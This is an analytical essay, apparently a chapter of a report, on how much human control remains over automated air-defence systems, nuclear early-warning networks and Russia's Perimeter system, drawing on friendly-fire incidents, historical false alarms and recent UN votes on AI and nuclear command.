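Moscow has its own missile defence, the A-135, with interceptors based around the city. Bode and Watts left it out of their catalogue because they found almost nothing public on its automation. Western analysts generally believe that its interceptors carry nuclear warheads, which would give Russia's leaders a strong reason to keep the launch decision to themselves, although the 37 seconds calculated above are an equally clear reason to delegate it, or at least to make it in advance. India has been more open about its ballistic missile defence, whose designers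 have described a system so automated that a person may be needed only to abort an interception.

| System | Who fixes the target, and how precisely? | What does the machine do? | Can a person stop it, and in how many seconds? | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | People set ranges of speed and heading | Searches, evaluates, tracks, fires, checks the result | Yes, in a few seconds at most | Fixed rules |
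| Aegis | Officers choose a track, or preset conditions do in automatic mode | Tracks, ranks and guides missiles; can fire in automatic mode | Yes; about 30 seconds in all against a supersonic sea-skimmer | Fixed rules, as far as is known |
| Patriot | Operators approve a track, or flight profiles decide in automatic mode | Classifies, ranks, then recommends or fires | Yes; a few seconds in automatic mode | Fixed rules, as far as is known |
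| S-400 | Not public | Detects and tracks; reportedly engages up to 36 targets | Not public; fires nine or ten seconds after detection | Not public |
| Moscow's A-135 | Not public | Not public | Not public; perhaps 37 seconds from re-entry to impact | Not public |

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

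The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) heading straight for them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired because they believed they were defending themselves.

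Patriot displayed the wrong symbol because its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many such missiles available around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Bode and Watts describe the algorithm as "trained on a data set", which sounds like machine learning, but the British summary describes criteria that people had programmed. A definition of autonomy that covered only learned models would therefore have excluded this failure.

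The board also criticised Patriot's firing doctrine and training. The army taught crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". This crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

They also had little to check the symbol against. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone,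 not that the computer had decided to fire.

The board listed eight contributory factors in all, including the aircraft's route planning. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The American investigators put more weight on the transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that they found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules.

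Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it and the unit it was protecting. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

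The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two batteries of the same type can make the same error about the same aircraft, and the command centre's designation followed a report from one of them. The published summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found, again without giving details, that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the military disciplined nobody.

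### One error in 20,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight as successfully intercepted and the ninth as probably intercepted, and none caused damage or deaths.

But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, many of the alarms raised by even a very accurate classifier will be false. Suppose it recognised every real missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Patriots actually shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties, but by Bode and Watts's count those two made up 18 per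 cent of the system's 11 engagements.

The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not mount. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted the military to fix its encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war.

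Bode and Watts treat the shootdowns as cases of automation bias, or over-trust. The US Army thought it had good reason to trust Patriot. According to official figures, the system destroyed 79 per cent of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia in 1991, although a congressional report put its overall success rate below 9 per cent. Between the wars, the army reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. The officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

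Supervision is also difficult. An operator has almost nothing to do for hours, which makes it hard to stay alert, and may then have seconds to judge whether software with more than three million lines of code has made a mistake. Operators who rarely make the system's decisions themselves lose the knowledge they need to question them.

Automation bias probably explains only part of the Tornado case. The crew trusted the symbol, but they also had no access to most of the information that might have contradicted it. A more sceptical operator might have waited, but waiting would have looked reckless if the missile had been real.

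### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, and its crew were in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The airliner appeared on radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire at 10:51.

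In between, the crew told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacker might, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. A senior officer could have caught the error by checking the display but did not. Bode and Watts report that some analysts call this "under-trust", the opposite of automation bias, because the crew disregarded correct information from Aegis.

The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. The system could not determine an aircraft's type, so its operators had to judge that themselves. The investigators thought the stress of combat had probably contributed to the mistake. But the system's design was also relevant. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned the old number to a Navy attack aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about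 the change. The Navy later altered the displays to remove obvious sources of error.

A nearby frigate, USS Sides, did not have Aegis but received the same radar data through a link between the ships. Its captain decided that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane and did not fire. The data could therefore support the right conclusion, but this does not prove that Aegis caused the mistake on the Vincennes, because the Vincennes was in the gunfight and the Sides was not.

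People decided to fire on Flight 655, so a definition based on the human role would not have classed the Vincennes as autonomous that morning. Requiring a human decision does not help much if the person deciding has four minutes, bad information and a reason to expect an attack. After an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy had loosened its rules of engagement and told captains to protect their ships first.

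### Errors in recent wars

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, during an attack by Yemen's Houthi movement. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18.

The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had failed intermittently throughout the cruise, and the people on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shared aircraft positions kept dropping out. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was running. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025)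 also attributes the loss partly to a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

Investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy also found the IFF problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. People had to decide quickly with too little information because an identification system had failed, as in the Tornado case 21 years earlier.

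On 2 March 2026, local time, early in the US-Israeli war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es. All six aviators survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), which did not name the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* reported a general view that a Patriot was responsible, but also a Wall Street Journal story that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. If the Journal's sources were right, the case has little to do with automated ground defences. Ground defences were certainly not responsible for the loss of an American F-16 on 4 December 2026, because another American aircraft shot it down, according to Toropin (2026), *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

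None of these accounts establishes that a defence system fired in automatic mode. Their silence is only weak evidence that this never happened in these wars, because a successful automatic interception gives nobody a reason to hold an inquiry and armed forces keep their rules of engagement secret.

### Has the accepted standard of control fallen?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of using such systems have lowered the standard of human control that governments accept. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, which at least 60 states operate. Of these, 11 are short-range, 11 cover a wider area and 6 defend against ballistic missiles. They described each system's automatic functions, its upgrades over time and, where they could, its response time and how many targets it could handle at once. They then studied the Patriot shootdowns and three airliner disasters: the Vincennes case, Malaysia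 Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020.

They conclude that upgrades gradually turned operators from active controllers into supervisors, without governments ever openly deciding that this was acceptable. This role became normal through practice, and states may now bring that standard to the UN talks. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which opposes autonomous weapons and wants a treaty, wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to operate within the bounds of meaningful human control.

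The evidence that technology has changed is better than the evidence that standards have. The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and Bode and Watts warn that its entries are only indicative. Their case studies are all failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often supervision works. The operating mode is also uncertain in both later airliner cases. Iran said its operator had mistaken Flight 752 for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts think this suggests the system was in manual mode, because an airliner would not have matched the computer's profile for a cruise missile.

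The standard has not always moved in the same direction. After 2003 the US military required Patriot crews to get specific permission from an air force authority before engaging. Hawley judged that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile leaves too little time to ask for permission. Bode and Watts regard changes like this as tactical and see no deeper reassessment of automation in them.

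Defenders of these systems reply that they save lives and mostly shoot at plainly military targets. Sari points out that those targets have so far been mainly missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. The United States exempts supervised defensive systems from its senior review for similar reasons, and Czechia has asked that the UN description exclude air defence altogether. The nine Iraqi missiles of 2003 support the defenders' argument, because a crew that took its time examining each one would have let some through.

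The strength of the reply depends largely on the weapon's range. A Phalanx fires at objects in the last kilometre or two before they hit its own ship, where airliners are unlikely to be. Patriot, Buk and the long-range missiles on Aegis ships can reach airliners' cruising altitudes. The Buk missile that destroyed Flight 17 killed 298 people in airspace still open to civilian traffic.

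## Early-warning networks and their false alarms

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. Officers watching for a nuclear attack usually have longer, but they too depend on distant sensors and software that interprets the data. An early-warning network produces an assessment of whether an attack is under way, and its officers have no weapon to fire. Commanders use the assessment to decide whether to move their forces or, at worst, ask a president for a launch order.

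### From heat to an assessment

Much of the public detail about the American network comes from a Senate inquiry into two false alarms in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and software compares it with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. These signatures are in effect a target profile. Other events on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat, and the United States accepted false alarms rather than risk missing a launch.

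Radars then look for the missile itself. They track solid objects, and a computer can use a track to predict where an object will land. A large fire may look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Radars can also track a dead satellite falling from orbit, which has no burning motor. Military planners call the use of two physically different kinds of evidence "dual phenomenology".

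A rough calculation shows why it helps to require confirmation from both satellites and radars. In 1979 American officers held 78 conferences about detections that might have indicated a threat to North America. Suppose satellites and radars each produced 40 such false indications a year, at random times, and officers treated any two within ten minutes of each other as confirmation. A chance match would occur about once every 16 years, and far less often if the two also had to agree on the place and the number of missiles. But the calculation assumes the errors are independent. Requiring a match offers no protection against a fault in a computer that handles both kinds of data.

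The conferences had three levels. Duty officers at four command posts held the first, senior commanders joined the second, and the third, which nobody had ever convened, would have brought in the president. William Odom, a military aide in the White House, listened to a second-level call on 3 October 1979 and described it the same day in a memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). According to the memo, one of three radars on the West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile towards the sea off Oregon. The duty officer held back because no second radar confirmed the track, and then the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling from orbit.

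### The minutes available

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The warning times in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, divide that half hour roughly as follows:

| Minutes after launch | What the network can detect | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Satellites detect the burning motors | 25–30 |
| About 15 | Long-range radars track the missiles | About 15 |
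| 30 | Impact | 0 |

Officers still have to assess the data, reach the president and explain the situation, and the order has to reach the missile crews in time for them to launch. If assessment and briefing took four minutes after the radar detection, and sending and carrying out the order took five, the president would have six minutes to decide. Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, estimated the decision time at three to seven minutes. A president could gain about ten more minutes by acting on satellite data alone, without waiting for radar to confirm the attack.

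Submarines can fire from much closer. In the 1960s, the radars that watched for launches off the North American coast gave only three to seven minutes' warning in total, which would have left almost no time for a decision.

### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which ran US bombers and land-based missiles, received the same warning. The missiles were part of a simulated attack used to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

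The simulation was convincing by design. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president on board.

In an explanation attached to Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that the display at NORAD showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles while radars that were working normally detected none. The satellites showed no launches either. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly, and officers there noticed within a minute that it did not match NORAD's display. Brown wrote that they had judged the attack false in less than six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short entry on an air force history site, gives eight minutes for NORAD's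 assessment, which is longer than Gates estimated the president would have to decide.

Gates also described an aide phoning Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Gates linked the call to this alarm, but Forden puts the alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and a 3 a.m. call fits the next case better.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

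NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. Each message had the format of a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of those zeros with twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

The first sign came on 28 May, when one command post's screen showed 2,020 missiles and another's showed 9,000, both for only a few seconds. Nobody raised an alert. The longer alarm began at about 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. The times below come from *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), which is another memo from Brown to Carter, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023), which reconstructs the events from declassified documents.

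| Minutes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | Its duty officer sends crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
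| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a first-level conference; soon the screen shows 220 intercontinental missiles that have supposedly already landed |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a second-level conference |
| 26 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 32 | The conference ends; Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

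Officers told the Senate inquiry that they recognised the error within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts' screens disagreed. NORAD's screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false numbers, and NORAD's staff could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else.

Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error returned. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the backup command centre's showed 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD quickly rejected the warning, but the alert lasted 17 minutes. A software change made after the first alarm did not catch the second.

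Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly evaluated the false data and prevented any irrevocable step. Podvig is much less reassured. The officers had sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave great weight to a screen of random numbers and called the more serious conference nine minutes after NORAD had rejected the warning. Both judgements fit the record. Officers did not come close to launching missiles, but they took half an hour to end an alarm they had recognised as false almost from the start, and a real missile would have landed by then.

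### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Soviet radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an American attack, and satellites were expected to double that. American warning satellites look down on the Earth, while the Soviet ones watched its edge at a shallow angle. This was meant to make a rising missile appear against black space and to let the atmosphere absorb most of the light reflected from clouds.

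Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Moscow time, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) suggests that high clouds then reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. The computer reported one missile launch, then four more. This explanation is a reconstruction, but it would explain why the Soviet Union apparently stationed another satellite the following year to watch the same fields from a different angle.

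Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite control centre, judged the alarm false in less than five minutes. He explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles", and he also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars could not yet confirm or refute the warning. When the missiles should have come into range some minutes later, the radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) reports that Petrov could relax only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles would have hit.

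Popular accounts probably overstate Petrov's role when they credit him with preventing a nuclear war. The computer had already sent its alert to the general staff automatically, and several levels of command stood between Petrov and any decision to launch. Soviet forces then would probably have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. But Petrov could not be sure of that, and his reasoning would have helped little if the clouds had caused 500 false launch detections instead of five.

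### Decision support or part of a weapon?

A warning network is hard to fit into any definition of an autonomous weapon. It cannot engage a target, so it fails the usual capability test. Its makers intend it to inform people, so it also fails a purpose test. The ICRC would classify it as decision support and exclude it. The question of who fixes the target, one of the four asked about missiles and air defences, does not apply to it.

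An early-warning system's output can determine what people do, even when a person gives the order. Before June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. The fault at NORAD therefore started the engines of nuclear bombers almost as surely as a direct electrical connection would have. Afterwards, the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data under most conditions. This gave the officer some judgment to exercise without changing anyone's formal authority.

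A president would be in a similar position, with a few minutes to decide and almost all the available information coming through the network. Under a test based on the human role, this would count as human control. Whether that classification is right depends on factors rarely included in the test, such as whether anyone can see the raw sensor data and has time to look at it.

Some sensors also serve weapons directly. In 1991, American warning satellites detected Iraqi Scud launches and helped alert Patriot batteries. The large Don-2N radar near Moscow guides the A-135 interceptors and also contributes to early warning, according to *Early warning*, an overview of the Russian system as of 2026. The same radar could be part of a weapon in one role and decision support in the other, depending largely on whether a definition, such as the UN's of September 2026, counts a network as part of the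 weapon it serves. The distinction is even less clear where a state links warnings to launch orders, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter.

Widening the definition to treat every warning network as a weapon would cover equipment that states will not give up and that, in all three alarms, also supplied some of the evidence that no attack was under way. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in NORAD's system alone. Hart and Goldwater thought that nobody could do the work of missile warning without the computers. It would make more sense to regulate how the network informs a decision, for example by requiring two independent kinds of sensor and a direct view of what each detects.

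### What AI could add

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats. The case for AI is strongest at the first step of warning, where software separates rocket motors from other heat sources. A model trained on decades of launches, fires and reflections might identify more of the harmless events, and identify them sooner. It might also detect contradictions between sensors faster than a tired officer would.

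Software could save only a limited amount of time because it cannot let a radar detect missiles below the horizon. Radar confirmation would still come about halfway through the flight. In the earlier example, cutting assessment and briefing from four minutes to one would give the president nine minutes instead of six. That gain is worthwhile, but a larger one would require leaders to trust the satellites and the model enough to act before radar could confirm the attack.

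Reducing false alarms would not make the remaining alarms trustworthy, because real attacks are even rarer for early-warning networks than they were for Patriot. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, 78 false alarms a year means 78,000 for every real attack, and a model that removed nine in ten would still leave 7,800. Officers would also see alarms less often, and might take each one more seriously than it deserved. In 1980, Brown worried about the opposite, that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

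Training data are a harder problem because armed forces have recorded many missile tests but no mass nuclear attack, so developers would have to simulate one. A model trained on simulations might have classified the display of November 1979 as a real attack, unless it also checked satellite and radar data. Past data would also have lacked the reflections that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm, if the alignment that produced them had never occurred while the new system was operating.

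Errors in older systems could be obscure too. Nobody could replicate the 1979 failure exactly, and the suspect chip of 1980 did not fail again when tested. But the random twos looked wrong. Podvig asks what would have happened if officers had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. They could have telephoned NORAD, as they did in 1980, but the call might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its conclusion. A model that combined satellite and radar data into one plausible picture could also hide any disagreement between them, which officers most need to see.

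Podvig nevertheless thinks that the technology matters less than the assumptions behind the procedures. Officers who expect an attack at any minute will follow a checklist written for an attack, whether the warning comes from a chip or a neural network. This is a good reason not to blame AI for every weakness of a future system, and a reason to change the procedures before adding a source of warnings that officers are more likely to believe.

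### Networks being rebuilt

Governments are rebuilding these networks. The United States is buying new infrared satellites, including many for low orbits. The Pentagon has reported for years that China is building satellites and radars that would let it launch missiles on warning of an attack.

Russia has rebuilt most of its radar network, but its satellites are in worse shape. *Early warning* lists four that may have been working in January 2026, enough to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but suggests that reliable detection would probably take ten. Orbital data from late 2025 pointed to only one working satellite, although this is uncertain because the newer type may not need to hold its orbit so exactly. The radar and command centre of Moscow's missile defence are receiving a software upgrade, but little is public about what it will change.

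With too few early-warning satellites, Russia has less warning time and lacks a second kind of evidence to check against its radar. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a Trident missile, and President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to consult military advisers about a nuclear attack. Forden argues that Yeltsin must have been able to see that no mass attack was following, because Russia's satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock. If this happened during a gap in satellite coverage, better software could analyse the radar track more closely, but it could not replace the missing satellite observations.

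## Perimeter and the promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch

A country that fears a surprise attack on its capital can plan to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report one, but the report may be false. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built an alternative called Perimeter, which was meant to get a launch order to the surviving missiles after an attack had killed the leaders who would normally give it. In the best-informed accounts, a crew in a bunker had to act before the system could retaliate. Popular accounts call it the Dead Hand and often describe a machine that could retaliate entirely by itself. Several governments have since promised to keep nuclear weapons under "human control", but it is unclear whether a crew like Perimeter's would satisfy that promise.

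### How the system works

Russia's nuclear forces normally receive their orders through a chain of command, in which a national command centre manages the use of nuclear weapons on the decision of the country's highest political and military leaders (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020). An attacker would try to destroy the headquarters, cables and antennas that connect those leaders to the missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel and communications specialist, had the job of perfecting a "troubled system, partially automatic" that would still work under such an attack (West Hawaii Today, 2012). Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

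The fullest public description is in *The Dead Hand* (2009), a book by the American journalist David Hoffman. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes Hoffman's summary. Together with other accounts, it gives this sequence:

1. A "higher authority" that fears a nuclear attack sends a signal giving permission to launch if certain conditions are met later.
2. Duty officers go to their posts in hardened concrete globes deep underground.
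3. Sensors watch for signs that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory. Hoffman mentions seismic shocks, and other accounts add light, radioactivity and air pressure.
4. The system checks whether its links to the country's leaders still work.
5. If the leaders gave permission, the sensors have detected explosions and all the links are dead, the officers can launch the command rockets.
6. These rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight, they broadcast a launch order to the nuclear missiles waiting in their silos.

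A transmitter carried by rocket to an altitude of 1,000 kilometres has a clear line of sight to places about 3,400 kilometres away, so a few rockets could cover missile fields thousands of kilometres apart even if an attack had cut every cable out of Moscow.

The United States also had command rockets until 1991. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* describes the two systems as very similar. The main difference was that the American rockets relayed an order a commander had just given, whereas Perimeter's officers could act on permission from leaders who might already be dead.

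### Permission in advance

Other nuclear powers have delegated authority in advance. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach the president. Every British prime minister writes letters of last resort, which stay sealed in a safe on each missile submarine. The commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government, and one of the checks is reportedly whether BBC radio is still broadcasting. A British commander has to judge whether the conditions for opening the letter exist, whereas Perimeter relies on sensors for much of that assessment.

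Yarynich argued to Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about Perimeter for *Wired* in 2009, that delegation can make leaders less hasty. A leader with an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the missiles turned out to be real. Without Perimeter, the leader might have a few minutes to choose between launching on a possible false alarm and losing the chance to respond. In a false alarm like the one of September 1983, the sensors would detect no explosions, and the leader could switch the system off.

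This also helps explain why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. A system cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it, but Perimeter could still restrain the Soviet leaders who knew about it.

The argument is persuasive for a single false alarm but weaker for a long crisis. Leaders might leave the permission in force for days, when accidents and misunderstandings are most likely. The remaining conditions are also not independent, because a heavy conventional attack on command posts around Moscow would shake the ground and cut communications at the same time. Whether Perimeter would register this as a nuclear attack depends on its sensors and their thresholds, which Russia has not published.

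### How automatic is it?

For years many Western experts described Perimeter as entirely automatic. The War Zone quotes a 1993 *New York Times* story that drew on the research of Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied nuclear command. In that account, officials switch the system on by sending a coded message to the bunkers. If sensors then detect an attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders break, the system signals the rockets to launch. The quoted passage describes no role for the people in the bunkers.

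Yarynich replied in the same newspaper in February 1994, in an article headlined "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". The safety catch in the headline was the crew, which Blair's later accounts also included. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered a version without people, but the leadership rejected it. Nikita Khrushchev had talked of rockets that would fire automatically as early as 1959.

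The accounts still differ on details. Hoffman refers to more than one duty officer, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, describes a system in which one man with a launch button would have the power to retaliate. Some retired Soviet officers told American interviewers in the early 1990s that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch automatically.

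Yarynich's version deserves the most weight because he worked on the system. But Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed him, and Blair published with him in 2010, so their accounts add less independent support than three separate sources would. The Russian government has not released documents that would settle the matter. Most likely, Perimeter automated the checking of conditions and the delivery of the order, but required a small crew to act before the order could go out.

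That crew would have very little information. In 1980, American officers who saw false missile counts could telephone NORAD and look at data from other sensors. Perimeter's officers are supposed to act only when their links to the leadership have failed, so they could not reach the people best placed to correct a mistake. They could still refuse to launch, which may be the most valuable reason to have them there, but no one can know how many would refuse if they believed their country had just been destroyed.

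### Perimeter today

The commander of Russia's rocket forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it was functioning and had been "improved". Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what Yesin meant by either word. The original command rockets were modified SS-17 missiles, a type Russia retired in the 1990s, so a working system must use a different rocket.

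Neither officer said whether the crew is still there or how the system now checks its conditions. An improvement could mean a newer transmitter, better sensors or software that does more of the crew's work. Russia has not announced that Perimeter uses AI, and the original design did not need any, because fixed rules are enough to check whether a sensor reading has passed a threshold and whether a communications link is dead.

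### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in July 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States used similar language in its nuclear policy review that October and promised to keep a human "in the loop". Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy committed it to "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times.

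On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was China's first such commitment with the United States. It appears in the two governments' accounts of the meeting, but no treaty or means of verification backs it.

A month later, Congress included a related policy in the American defence act for fiscal year 2025, under which the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include validating communications from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The provision states the policy of one country, and a later Congress could change it.

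The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), proposed by Mexico and adopted on 1 December, demands that "human control and oversight" be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

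### The votes and the objections

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the voting results. All UN members debate disarmament in the First Committee, which votes before the full General Assembly does.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command resolution, First Committee | 115 | 8 | 44 |
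| Nuclear command resolution, General Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Its paragraph on the technical limitations of AI, General Assembly | 104 | 7 | 47 |
| Its paragraph putting the subject on the 2026 agenda, General Assembly | 104 | 8 | 44 |
| Broader resolution on military AI, General Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 |

The nuclear resolution was far more divisive than the broader one, and eight states voted against even scheduling another discussion. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, including the four whose earlier pledges the resolution mentions with approval. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States and Russia both voted no.

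Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote, as recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate argued that states should not separate nuclear AI from the wider balance of strategic forces, and that the discussion should take place mainly among countries with nuclear weapons. Russia also called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. Without agreed definitions, it said, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

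The point about definitions is partly right. None of these promises explains how much a person must know or do to be in control, and Perimeter shows how widely they could be interpreted. But the American and Chinese leaders avoided having to define AI. Their promise that a human will control the decision to use nuclear weapons applies whether the machine that might otherwise make it runs on a neural network or a seismometer. Russia could make the same promise without waiting for a definition.

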